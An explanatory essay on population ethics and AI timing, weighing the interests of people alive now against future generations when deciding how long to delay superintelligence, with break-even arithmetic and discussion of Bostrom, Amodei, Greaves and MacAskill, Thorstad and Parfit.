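# People alive now and future generations in decisions about AI risk

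## The decision and the people it affects

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to, and much of the argument about their work is over how fast they should go. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most diseases and perhaps reverse ageing, so building it sooner could save people who would otherwise die first. But a superintelligence that escaped human control might kill everyone, so building it later could also save people if researchers can use the extra time to make that less likely.

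How long to wait depends on facts about AI that nobody knows very well, and on whose interests count. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people and prevent all future generations from existing. Two people could agree on every fact about AI and still differ by a factor of thousands on how much a year's delay must reduce the risk to be justified, if one counts only the people alive now and the other also counts future generations.

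In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) argues from the interests of the 8 billion people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom therefore objects to the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a roulette player who puts the gun down stays healthy. He compares the decision to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation might kill her, but without it she faces a small daily risk of death that adds up. She could wait for a better surgeon but might die before then. To quantify the benefit of superintelligence, Bostrom supposes that people alive now have an average of 40 years left without it and about 1,400 with it, which is how long they could expect to live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old.

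The comparison with a heart patient, who risks her own life, is limited because whoever launches a superintelligence risks everyone's, including the lives of people who would rather not take that risk. Future generations also have a stake, but Bostrom deliberately leaves them for later work.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, also takes up this choice in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He nevertheless wants to slow down, because he thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. He also rejected the comparison of AI development to a roll of dice with fixed odds, because the size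 of the risk depends on what builders and governments do. This matters to the case for slowing down, since waiting could not improve the odds if they were fixed.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) finds the delays that Anthropic and Amodei offer absurdly short. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it in research on making AI more capable. For the whole industry, Amodei suggests a compulsory wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 km/h, and he wants the companies to stop.

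### The living and future people

"The living" means everyone alive at the time of the decision, including a baby born that morning and a woman of ninety. "Future people" means people not yet conceived, whose existence may depend on the decision, such as a child who might be born in 2090.

On an impersonal view, one outcome can be better than another without being better for any particular person. Suppose everyone alive freely chose to have no children and died content. Someone with an impersonal view can still think this worse than a long and happy human future, even though nobody would be left to miss that future.

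The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in all the lives ever lived. It is the best-known impersonal view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* treats it as the standard example. In an example from the online survey *Population Ethics*, a world of 100 people at a well-being level of 10 is as good as a world of 200 people at a level of 5, because each totals 1,000 units. On this view, we can improve the world either by making existing people happier or by adding happy people.

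On a person-affecting view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. If a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, the world is no worse on this view, because there is nobody for whom it is worse. *Population Ethics* quotes Jan Narveson's slogan, "We are in favor of making people happy ...". The slogan depends on the premise that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. The usual argument for this premise is that someone who exists in only one of two outcomes has no level of well-being in the other, so there is nothing to compare.

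Philosophers define this view differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, the person-affecting intuition is that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person, which protects people who are not yet born but will be. Bostrom uses the term more narrowly, for the interests of people who already exist. The gap between these versions is narrower here than in many debates, because a decision that might end humanity leaves no unborn person certain to exist. Elliott Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, notes that such views typically never require anyone, other things equal, to raise the probability that extra people come into existence. Preventing extinction raises that probability, so on these views most of the reason to prevent it has to come from the people it would kill.

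The last term, existential risk, means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe. So would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it killed no one. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. Reducing existential risk is among the most important goals for anyone who accepts the total view, and for longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future are a key moral priority.

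### A break-even rule for delay

How much safety must a delay buy before it is worth having? The rule below is back-of-the-envelope arithmetic, and so is every threshold worked from it. None of the works named here is its source. It needs seven quantities:

- P, the number of the living;
- N, the number of future people who will never exist if humanity dies out;
- w, the weight of one future life against one present life, from 0 to 1;
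- r, the risk of extinction from launching now;
- D, the number of deaths that safe AI would prevent each year;
- d, the length of the delay in years;
- Δ, the amount by which the delay lowers the risk.

Launching now brings a chance r of losing everyone, so the expected loss is r(P + wN). Waiting costs Dd deaths for certain. It also leaves a chance r − Δ of catastrophe at the end, which would take the future people and whoever among the living had survived the wait. The expected loss from waiting is therefore Dd + (r − Δ)(P − Dd + wN). Comparing the two, delay wins if

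Δ(P + wN) > (1 − r + Δ)Dd

The left side is the expected number of lives that the lower risk saves. The right side is the number of deaths during the wait, multiplied by the chance that the later launch goes well. The multiplier avoids counting anyone twice, because a person who dies during a wait that ends in catastrophe would otherwise have died in the catastrophe. When r is small, the multiplier is close to 1 and the right side is roughly Dd.

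The exchange rate is the fall in extinction risk that would justify one year's delay. If only the living count (w = 0), it is about 0.8 percentage points, because Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, out of 8 billion people. A year's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk from 5% to 4%, but not if only to 4.5%.

The figure of 0.8 is simply the share of humanity that dies each year, so it is easy to check. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, report 63 million deaths in 2025 in a population of around 8.2 billion. INED's *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute, has 7.7 deaths per thousand people for 2026. (These rest on the same United Nations data, so their agreement is no great surprise.)

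By this standard, a small reduction in risk is enough to justify a short delay. A delay of 14 days would lose about 2.4 million lives, which a cut in risk of 0.03 percentage points would offset. A delay of 60 to 90 days would require a cut of 0.13 to 0.19 points, and Amodei's delay of a year or two would require 0.8 to 1.6. If the initial risk is more than a few per cent, and if extra time "greatly" reduces it as Amodei expects, his delay is well worth it for people alive now, even without counting future generations.

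A long delay has to reduce the risk by more to break even, partly because the world's population is getting older. In the United Nations series in Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024), annual deaths rise from 63.6 million in 2026 to 73.7 million in 2035. That is about 685 million deaths over the ten years, including those of a few children not yet born in 2026. If the risk starts at 10%, a ten-year delay has to lower it to about 2% to break even. If it starts at 50%, the delay only has to lower it to about 45%, because many of the people who die during the delay would have had an even chance of dying without it.

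### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts deaths without considering how many years of life each person loses. A person who dies at 88 during the delay counts as much as a child killed in an AI catastrophe. If safe AI would give both of them another 1,400 years, this is about right, because they lose nearly the same number of years. If it would only cure some diseases and leave lifespans much as they are, the child loses far more, and requiring a 0.8-point reduction in risk to justify a year's delay is too strict.

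Counting lives also goes wrong when the risk is very high. Suppose that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone whenever it came. The rule then counts launching it today and launching it in ten years as equally bad, because the same people die either way. Almost everyone would prefer to wait, because waiting gives 8 billion people ten more years of life. The higher the risk, the more the rule undervalues waiting.

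Safe AI would not end ordinary deaths at once, although the exchange rate is also based on that assumption. Even Amodei hopes only that AI will cure most major diseases, over five to ten years. This lag matters less than the share of deaths that AI would ever prevent. If cures arrive five years after a launch, delaying the launch by a year still delays them by a year. But if AI prevented only half of ordinary deaths, the exchange rate would fall to about 0.4 points.

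Finally, the rule treats AI as the only thing that could end humanity. Bostrom expects other technologies to make the world more dangerous over time, and a longer wait means longer exposure to them, which is a reason to launch sooner.

### Counting future people at full weight

Suppose instead that w = 1, so that a future life counts as much as a present one, and let N be 100 trillion. This number is only illustrative, though people who expect humanity to survive for a very long time often have larger ones in mind. One year of delay now breaks even if it cuts the risk by about one part in 1.6 million, compared with about one part in 130 when w = 0.

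Suppose a one-year delay lowers the risk from 5% to 4.9%. Among people alive now, the delay saves 8 million lives in expectation but leads to about 59 million deaths, so they should refuse it. Counting future people reverses the answer, because the same reduction in risk saves another 100 billion lives in expectation, too many for the 59 million deaths to affect the decision.

Counting billions of future people, rather than trillions, is enough to change the result. The projections in Statistics Times imply about 9.4 billion births between 2026 and 2100. Counting those people fully and ignoring everyone born later lowers the exchange rate from 0.8 points to less than 0.4.

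A forum post, *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents*, contains a starker case, in which superintelligence can arrive today with a 50% risk of extinction or in 70 years with a 1% risk. On the post's reasoning, a 55-year-old who cared only about herself might reasonably choose to launch today, while anyone who cared about all future generations would find that choice abhorrent. The break-even rule gives much the same results. For the living as a group, the safer launch would save an expected 3.9 billion lives, but about 4.3 billion people would die during the wait, even at today's death toll, so launching today is narrowly better for them. Even if all 8 billion died during those 70 years, the most that could, some 8.2 billion future people counted at full weight would be enough to make waiting the better choice. Projected births to 2100 exceed that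 number.

One reply to the post objected to its labels, arguing that the divide is between longtermists and everyone else and has little to do with selfishness. That seems right, because a person who sets w at 0 may still care a great deal about 8 billion strangers.

Most positions on this question differ over w, the weight given to future people relative to the living. Holders of the total view set w at 1. People with person-affecting views set it at or near 0, as do those who see the living as a coalition whose members owe loyalty to one another first. A middle group gives future people some weight, but less than the living. People also disagree about N, because if AI systems that replaced humanity counted as future people, there might still be future people after human extinction.

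## The case for counting future people equally

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger.

If only people alive now count, most people are right that the difference between peace and the smaller war is greater than the difference between the two wars. In a world of 8 billion, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion people and the larger war kills 80 million more. But the 80 million survivors of the smaller war could eventually rebuild. Parfit pointed out that the Earth should stay habitable for at least a billion years, and that civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the survivors die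 too, nearly all the people who could have lived never will.

The argument for putting the future first has four premises:

- A person's well-being matters just as much whenever she lives.
- If people who would have had good lives never exist, that is a loss.
- The future could contain vastly more people than the present.
- Some of what people do now affects whether that future happens.

If all four claims are true, the acts that affect whether humanity has a long future matter more than almost anything else. William MacAskill's shorter version, in *What We Owe The Future* (2022), is that future people matter, there may be a great many of them, and we can improve their lives. He doubts that these claims are particularly controversial, but his version omits the most disputed of the four, that it is a loss if people never exist.

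The claim about time is easier to accept. In another of Parfit's examples, someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child later cuts herself on it. The injury seems just as bad whether it happens next week or in a hundred years. Even a low discount rate on future well-being has strange results. At 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 21,000 deaths in a thousand years, and the whole future of a population that stayed the same size for ever would count for only about 100 years of its present well-being.

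In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest discount of this kind would defeat their argument. They report a near-universal consensus among moral philosophers against such discounting. Economists are more divided. In a survey they cite, only 38% of specialists in discounting favoured a rate of zero.

Even people with person-affecting views can give equal weight to people living at different times. They can think that a woman living in 2090 will matter as much as anyone alive today, without thinking it would be a loss if she never existed.

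### Astronomical waste

The classic argument for putting the future first comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), published 23 years before Bostrom's paper on what the living should want. Bostrom argues that an advanced civilisation could use the energy that stars pour into empty space to support people with good lives, so for each year before humanity settles space, some of those lives never happen.

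His more cautious estimate assumes biological people. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10 trillion (10¹³) stars. If an average star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. Each second of delay would then lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

The estimate rises if computers could run human minds. Machines around a single star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and Bostrom assumes the human brain needs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. That allows 10²⁵ minds per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster, so each century of delay would lose about 10³⁸ lives, or 10²⁹ a second. He sets aside a still higher estimate, 10⁴⁶ a century, because no known technology could use energy in the ways it requires.

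Bostrom thinks utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed, even though settling space one second earlier would add at least 10 trillion lives. Suppose the stars could support people for another billion years. A delay of 10 million years would waste 1% of that time. Because extinction would waste all of it, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point also saves 1% of the future, in expectation. Bostrom estimates that a one-point reduction would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, since galaxies last for billions. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last only years or decades.

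On these figures, waiting a year is worth it if it reduces the risk of extinction by one part in a billion. If only people alive now count, the reduction has to be about 0.8 percentage points, almost 8 million times as large. Bostrom's result depends on how long the future could last, but hardly at all on the size of the future population. If the universe could hold ten times as many people, extinction would be ten times worse, but a year's delay would also lose ten times as many lives.

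Bostrom's argument does not require utilitarianism. Someone who values friendship or noble character as well as happiness can accept it, as long as much of what she values adds up across people. He also says that it could hold even if we discount the future somewhat, but a constant yearly discount would undermine it, because even a rate of 1% would make a life a million years from now worth practically nothing.

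### Strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill argue that the far future, roughly everything more than 100 years away, should come first even in ordinary decisions about money and careers. On their version of strong longtermism, the best options in the most important decisions people face today are close to the best for the far future, and do much more good there than in the near future. The latest version of their paper is the second chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad edited. The figures below are from the 2021 version.

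The argument starts with the best evidence-backed way known to help people now, which is providing bednets against malaria. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. To do more good than this, a gift aimed at the far future needs some combination of a large future population and a real chance of affecting it.

The main estimate in "The Case for Strong Longtermism" is that the expected number of future people is at least 10²⁴, counting any descendants of comparable moral status, even digital ones. The paper also gives a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴ (100 trillion), the number who would live if Earth supported 10 billion people a century for a million years.

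These are averages over many possible futures, so a small chance of an enormous population can affect them more than the most likely outcome does. A 50% chance that humanity dies out soon only halves the expected number of future people. But a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years makes the expected number 100 times greater than the restricted estimate.

Greaves and MacAskill then estimate how many lives $100 saves by reducing various risks:

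| Use of $100 | 10¹⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's search for large asteroids, 1996–2012 | 0.05 | 500 | 500 million |
| Finding the remaining very large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making AI safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

If the future holds 10²⁴ people, everything in the table easily beats bednets. If it holds 10¹⁴, bednets do better than pandemic preparation and far better than looking for more asteroids, and only AI safety beats them by a wide margin.

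The AI figures are also the most speculative. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming century, and that a billion dollars spent well would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Together these assumptions give a billion dollars at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The 0.1% is conservative compared with the expert estimates they cite, which range from 1% to 10%. But they have no data to support the claim that a billion dollars would prevent 1% of catastrophes, and they acknowledge that hard quantitative evidence is lacking.

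Advocates of counting future people equally also consider AI disasters in which a dictator uses superintelligence to rule the world, and billions of people live under his regime. Many people will exist whether or not this happens, and preventing it would improve their lives. Even someone who sees no loss in people never existing could therefore think prevention very important. This argument doesn't apply to a catastrophe that kills everyone, where the case for future people still depends on counting the lives that never happen as a loss.

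### Whether anyone can predict the far future

Matthew Barnett argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) that nobody can predict the effects of AI policy over very long periods. Experts disagree about what a housing law will do in 20 or 30 years, despite plenty of data. Nobody would start a devastating war because someone had calculated that it would do more good than harm over the next billion years. Barnett thinks we should treat AI the same way, and give most weight to the cures and prosperity it could bring people now.

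Most decisions, such as passing a housing law, have effects that fade or become impossible to trace. Greaves and MacAskill accept this but reply that some conditions, once they begin, last for an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest example. If everyone dies this century, we can be confident that there will be no people in a million years, even though we have no idea what people would otherwise be doing then.

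Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid that would destroy all complex life. He rejects it for AI, partly because AI systems might outlive us and build their own civilisation, and partly because a pause might only postpone the same transition to a world AI controls. He also thinks technologies such as aeroplanes and lifts became safer mainly through wide use, so a pause might interrupt the process that makes AI safe.

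Barnett's doubts about pauses are stronger than his comparison with housing, and they don't depend on predicting the next billion years. Whether a five-year pause would reduce the risk of extinction depends on engineering and politics over the next few years. If it wouldn't, the pause is useless to future people as well as to the living. If it would, it also affects the far future, assuming humanity could then survive for a long time.

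The argument also assumes that the future would be good on the whole. Greaves and MacAskill grant that reducing the risk of extinction would not be a benefit if future lives were mostly miserable. They imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future, and who might have backed spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence, without thinking of the benefits of science. They reply that we should still act on our best estimates, while allowing for possibilities we haven't thought of. That seems right, but her mistake is a reason to distrust detailed plans for the far future. Keeping humanity alive requires fewer guesses about what future people will need than designing their institutions would.

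### The living as a rounding error

Barnett also has a moral objection, which he would keep even if he thought the risk from AI was much higher. He says that if there could be more than 10²³ future people, then billions of living people "effectively become a rounding error in the calculation", which he finds ghastly. Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach raise a related worry in Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022) about how much longtermists would ask people to sacrifice today, and who would decide.

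One reply is that counting future people equally does not make the lives of people alive now matter any less. A single patient is a tiny fraction of the 8 billion people alive, but nobody concludes that her life barely matters. Likewise, people alive now are a small share of the total only because so many others might exist in the future.

This reply is correct, but it does not remove the worry. On Bostrom's figures, a century's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by one in ten million. Nearly everyone alive today would die during that century, including many whom safe AI might have saved. It is hard to believe that they should all accept this for such a small improvement in humanity's chances, even if each of them counts as much as anyone else.

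Greaves and MacAskill argue that we ought to do roughly what is best when the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint forbids it, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. They do not claim that the future justifies every sacrifice, and they reject the idea that long-term benefits to democracy could have justified the guillotine. Their main examples are choosing a charity or a career, which require relatively little sacrifice from most people in rich countries.

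A long delay to AI could lead to hundreds of millions of deaths, so it does not easily meet these conditions. Barnett compares a government that blocks medical progress to a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving a patient. But launching a dangerous superintelligence also exposes people to death without their consent. A rule against harming some people for the sake of others counts against both reckless launches and forced delays, and we can't use it to decide which is worse.

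A further problem is fanaticism, the philosophers' term for pursuing tiny chances of enormous benefits. Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁸. The gamble saves a million people in expectation, but almost certainly saves nobody. Many people would choose to save the thousand. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

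Greaves and MacAskill reply first by citing a proof by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, which starts from a sure benefit and lowers the chance of winning in small steps while making the prize much bigger each time. Each step looks like an improvement, but the last gamble is a tiny chance of a gigantic prize. Anyone who refuses it must say that at some step no prize, however large, could make up for a slightly lower chance of winning. Their second reply is that people wear helmets against risks of about one in a million, which is the chance of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride. They estimate that a billion dollars could reduce the risk from AI by ten times that amount.

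The second reply works for delays that substantially reduce risk, but not for a cut of one in a billion, which is well below the risks people usually bother about. A year's delay that lowers the risk by one percentage point avoids the rounding-error objection, because the benefit to people alive now is enough to justify it.

### Risks in later centuries

Thorstad raises a different objection, granting the total view but disputing the numbers. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics…* (2023; later version in *Ethics*, 2024), he argues that estimates like those of Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill greatly exaggerate the value of preventing extinction. His central point is that humanity could survive this century and still die out in the next.

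Suppose that the risk of extinction is the same in every century. Call it r, and let v be the number of people who live in each century that humanity survives. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Over a very long period, the expected number of future people is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

In the table below, v is 10 billion. The last column applies the break-even rule to each result to show roughly how much a year's delay must reduce the risk from AI.

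| Later risk per century | Chance of surviving ten centuries | Expected future people | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, for a million years | 100% | 100 trillion | 0.00006 points |
| 0.1% | 99% | 10 trillion | 0.0006 points |
| 1% | 90% | 1 trillion | 0.006 points |
| 20% | 11% | 40 billion | 0.13 points |

If humanity faces a 20% risk of destruction every century, the expected number of future people falls from 100 trillion to 40 billion. Thorstad notes that many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%. They usually treat this as a reason for urgency. But if the risk stays that high, saving humanity now achieves much less, because something else will probably destroy it within a few centuries.

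Assumptions about future risk can have a large effect on policy. Thorstad examines a published proposal to spend $250 billion on reducing the risk of deadly pandemics by 1%. On one set of assumptions, the original analysis put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If there is also a background risk of 20% per century, and the spending reduces the danger only in this century, Thorstad finds that the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Leading global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

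The number of future people could also be small without any catastrophe. Birth rates in most rich countries, and in many others, have fallen below the level that replaces the population. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates keep falling and then settle at 1.66 children per woman, so that only 20 to 30 billion more people ever live.

Thorstad's corrections do much less to weaken the case for putting the future first when the question is how long to delay AI. Counting even 20 billion future people equally lowers the exchange rate from 0.8 points to about 0.2. The new rate is still far above one part in a billion, but the drop is enough to change the decision about a delay that reduces the risk by half a point a year.

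The usual reply to Thorstad is that the risk will not stay constant. Humanity may be passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which it will be much safer. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and one in 100,000 in every century after that. The expected number of future people over a million years is then about 60 trillion. Even someone who gives this scenario only a 1% chance, and otherwise expects a constant risk of 20% per century, should expect about 640 billion future people, 16 times as many as if the risk were certain to stay at 20%.

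So the astronomical estimates depend on at least some chance that the danger will fall very low and stay there. Thorstad doubts that it will, and he is right that people who make these estimates often don't defend the assumption. Those who do sometimes say that superintelligence could protect humanity from other threats. That would make it especially valuable to build superintelligence safely, but nobody yet knows whether it could provide this protection.

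*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) rejects Thorstad's conclusion and mentions a possible future of 10⁵² happy lives. With a number that large, even a tiny chance of long-term safety would outweigh all of Thorstad's corrections. But an argument that depends on such a small chance faces the problem of fanaticism again.

### The repugnant conclusion

The main problem with the total view is that, for any world of flourishing people, however happy, it ranks some large enough population with lives barely worth living as better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and it does not depend on forecasts. Suppose one world has 10 billion people with wonderful lives, each at a well-being level of 100, and another has 2 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each at a level of 2. The first world contains 1 trillion units of well-being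 and the second contains 4 trillion, so the total view ranks the second higher.

Many philosophers consider this a good reason to reject the total view. But the conclusion is hard to avoid, as a variant of one of Parfit's arguments shows. The argument starts with the 10 billion people at level 100. Suppose each of them rises to 101, and another 1.99 trillion people are added at level 1, with lives just worth living. The original people are better off and the added people have lives worth living, so this looks like an improvement. Suppose all 2 trillion people then move to level 2. The total rises from 3 trillion units to 4 trillion and the inequality disappears, so this also looks like an improvement, yet the two changes together have turned the wonderful world into the drab one.

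In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists published a joint statement in *Utilitas* titled *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agreed that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, but they did not claim that the conclusion is true. Greaves and MacAskill were among the signatories, so the statement is hardly a neutral verdict on longtermism. But the signatories disagreed about which theory is best, and their statement shows that many specialists do not regard the repugnant conclusion as a decisive objection to a theory.

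One can also avoid the repugnant conclusion and still regard extinction as an enormous loss. On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its well-being is above some threshold. If the threshold is 10, adding 2 trillion people at level 2 makes the world worse. But if future people would mostly live at level 50, losing trillions of them would still be far worse than losing the 8 billion people alive today. A drawback of this view is that adding a person at level 5, who is glad to be alive, also makes the world worse.

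## The case for counting only people who exist or will exist anyway

The total view leads to the repugnant conclusion because it treats a person's happiness as a reason to create her. People with person-affecting views reject that premise. Jan Narveson, who wrote the slogan about making people happy rather than making happy people, first argued this way in 1967. He restates his reasons in *Population and Having Children Now*. Narveson argues that parents do not confer life on a child, because there is nobody to confer it on until the child exists.

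Someone who never exists has no complaint. Patients who die because a government withholds a cure could fairly object, but if a couple decide against having a child, nobody can object on the child's behalf. Parfit thought that an act could be wrong even if nobody could complain of it, but he admitted in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017) that the point about complaints has moral as well as psychological force. If a reckless company's AI killed everyone, the company would have wronged 8 billion people. It is much harder to say that it would also have wronged the trillions who might have come later, because they would never exist.

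Ordinary practice also fits this view. A woman who survives a car crash at 25 may go on to have children and grandchildren, and her descendants' combined well-being will usually be far greater than her own. But when economists put a value on road safety, they count the people saved and leave out their descendants. Broome (2005) wrote in *Should We Value Population* that he knew of no economist who had included them. If descendants did count, hospitals would have a strong reason to treat patients who might still have children before those who would not.

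Narveson now accepts that it is normally a good thing for people with good lives to exist, but he denies that this gives anyone a duty to create them or society a right to force people to do so. He thinks we may interfere with people's decisions about having children only to protect actual people, never for the sake of "fancied future possible persons". He does not discuss AI, but the same reasoning would count against making sick people wait for a cure so that a larger number of happy strangers can one day exist.

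### Who counts

People with person-affecting views disagree about whose interests matter:

- Presentists count people who are alive at the time of the decision.
- Necessitarians count people who exist or will exist whatever we decide.
- Actualists count everyone who does or will in fact exist, which may depend on what we decide.

In a hypothetical case, a government can either launch superintelligence now or enforce a worldwide pause. A hurried launch would cure Maria, who is 70, but would also cause an accident that kills Leo at 40. Leo's parents will conceive him next week, before either policy can affect them, so he will be born next year either way. A pause would let Leo live to 80, but the authority enforcing it would gradually become a tyranny. Zoe would be born under that tyranny in 2090 and have a miserable life. If the government launched now, she would never exist.

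| Person | Launch now | Enforce a pause | Who counts this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, aged 70 | 30 more good years | 10 more good years | All three |
| Leo, born next year either way | 40 good years | 80 good years | Necessitarians and actualists |
| Zoe, born in 2090 only after a pause | Never exists | 60 miserable years | Actualists, if the pause goes ahead |

Suppose a miserable year is as bad as a good year is good. Presentists would launch, because Maria gains 20 years. Necessitarians would enforce the pause, because Leo's extra 40 years outweigh Maria's 20.

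Actualists have no stable answer. If the government enforces the pause, Zoe will exist and her 60 years of misery will count, so it should have launched. If it launches, she will never exist and only Maria and Leo will count, so it should have enforced the pause. *The Morality of Causing People to Exist* describes a similar circle, in which a person's interests start to count when we decide to create her and stop counting when we change our minds.

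The other two versions also have problems. By next year Leo will be alive and presentists will count him, so a presentist government would regret a launch it had chosen a year earlier, even if it had learned nothing new. Necessitarians avoid this problem, but they ignore Zoe's misery even though the government can foresee it.

Bostrom's 2026 paper is presentist, meaning that it counts only people alive now. Moving to necessitarianism, which also counts people who will exist whatever we decide, would barely change the break-even rule. The population projections to 2100 imply about 125 million births a year, so counting even five years of births would lower the exchange rate only from about 0.8 points to 0.7.

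### The procreation asymmetry

Most people think that if a person's life would be miserable, that is a reason not to create them, whether or not they will exist. Defenders of person-affecting views therefore usually accept the procreation asymmetry, which holds that we have a reason not to create people whose lives would be miserable, but no reason to create people whose lives would be happy, apart from the effects on others.

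The asymmetry is hard to explain. Parfit imagines Sam, whose life would consist of 50 years of suffering. If Sam never exists, there is no one for whom that is better, so the usual argument against counting happy lives also seems to rule out counting his suffering. We could reply that Sam's life would be bad for him in itself, without comparing it with anything. But then, Parfit argues, a happy person's life can be good for her in itself, and we can benefit her by creating her. He allows that our reasons not to harm people may be stronger than our reasons to benefit them, but that would only be a difference of degree.

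Johann Frick gives a leading defence of the asymmetry in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). He argues that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, much as our reasons to keep promises are conditional on our having made them. You can comply with the duty to keep your promises by keeping the ones you make or by making none, and you fail only if you break one. So you have a reason not to make promises you will break, but no reason to make extra promises just so that you can keep them. In the same way, if we create someone, we should make sure that her life goes well. We can comply by creating a happy person or by creating nobody, and we fail only if we create a miserable one.

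Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find this account more plausible than earlier ones but dispute how much of the asymmetry it can explain. *Against Conditional Beneficence* is more critical, arguing that Frick's case rests on three conceptual errors. The comparison with promises is also open to question. Keeping a promise matters mainly because someone is relying on it, whereas a happy life seems worth having even if nobody was waiting for it. Someone who already believes that happy lives make the world better has little reason to think such lives resemble kept promises.

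The asymmetry also has a worrying implication about preventing extinction. Suppose humanity survives, 100 trillion more people live, and one in a thousand of them is miserable. If the happy lives cannot make up for those 100 billion miserable ones, preventing extinction appears to do more harm than good, even though extinction would kill 8 billion people.

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen draws on his earlier argument that the asymmetry does not support anti-natalism, the view that people should stop having children. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (2024), Theron Pummer suggests one way to resist anti-natalism. On his view, the happiness in a future life can make it permissible to create that life without making it obligatory. People may then go on having children despite the risk that some will be miserable, but nobody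 has to have a child for the sake of the child's happiness.

People making decisions about AI don't know who will exist or how well their lives will go. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) extends the asymmetry to decisions under this kind of uncertainty. He also discusses "hard" versions, on which creating good lives can never justify harming people who exist regardless of the choice. On a hard version, if a delay harms people alive now more than it helps them, no number of happy future people could justify it. On a softer version, such a delay could be permissible without being required.

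### When a policy changes who is born

Parfit's non-identity problem is the best-known objection to person-affecting views. In one of his examples, a community chooses between a cheap energy policy and an expensive one. The cheap policy would worsen global warming, and over several later centuries the resulting floods, droughts and heatwaves would kill many people and make life much worse for many more.

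The choice of policy also affects who those people are. It changes people's jobs and journeys, and so when they meet and conceive. A couple who conceive a month later have a different child, who goes on to have different children. After a few centuries, the two policies lead to entirely different populations. The people who die in the floods would therefore never have existed under the expensive policy. If their lives were worth living, the cheap policy was not worse for them and was better for the people who chose it, so on the person-affecting view it made nothing worse.

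Presentists and necessitarians reach this result because they don't count the people who die. Actualists do count them, but the cheap policy leaves none of them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

A dictatorship backed by superintelligence raises the same problem. It would harm the people already alive when it began. But a woman born under it 200 years later would probably never have existed if the dictator had failed. If her life is drab and unfree but still worth living, the dictatorship is not worse for her. Given the asymmetry, someone with a person-affecting view has a strong reason to prevent a tyranny that would make later generations miserable. But if those generations would have lives worth living, most of the reason to prevent it has to be the harm to people who would exist anyway.

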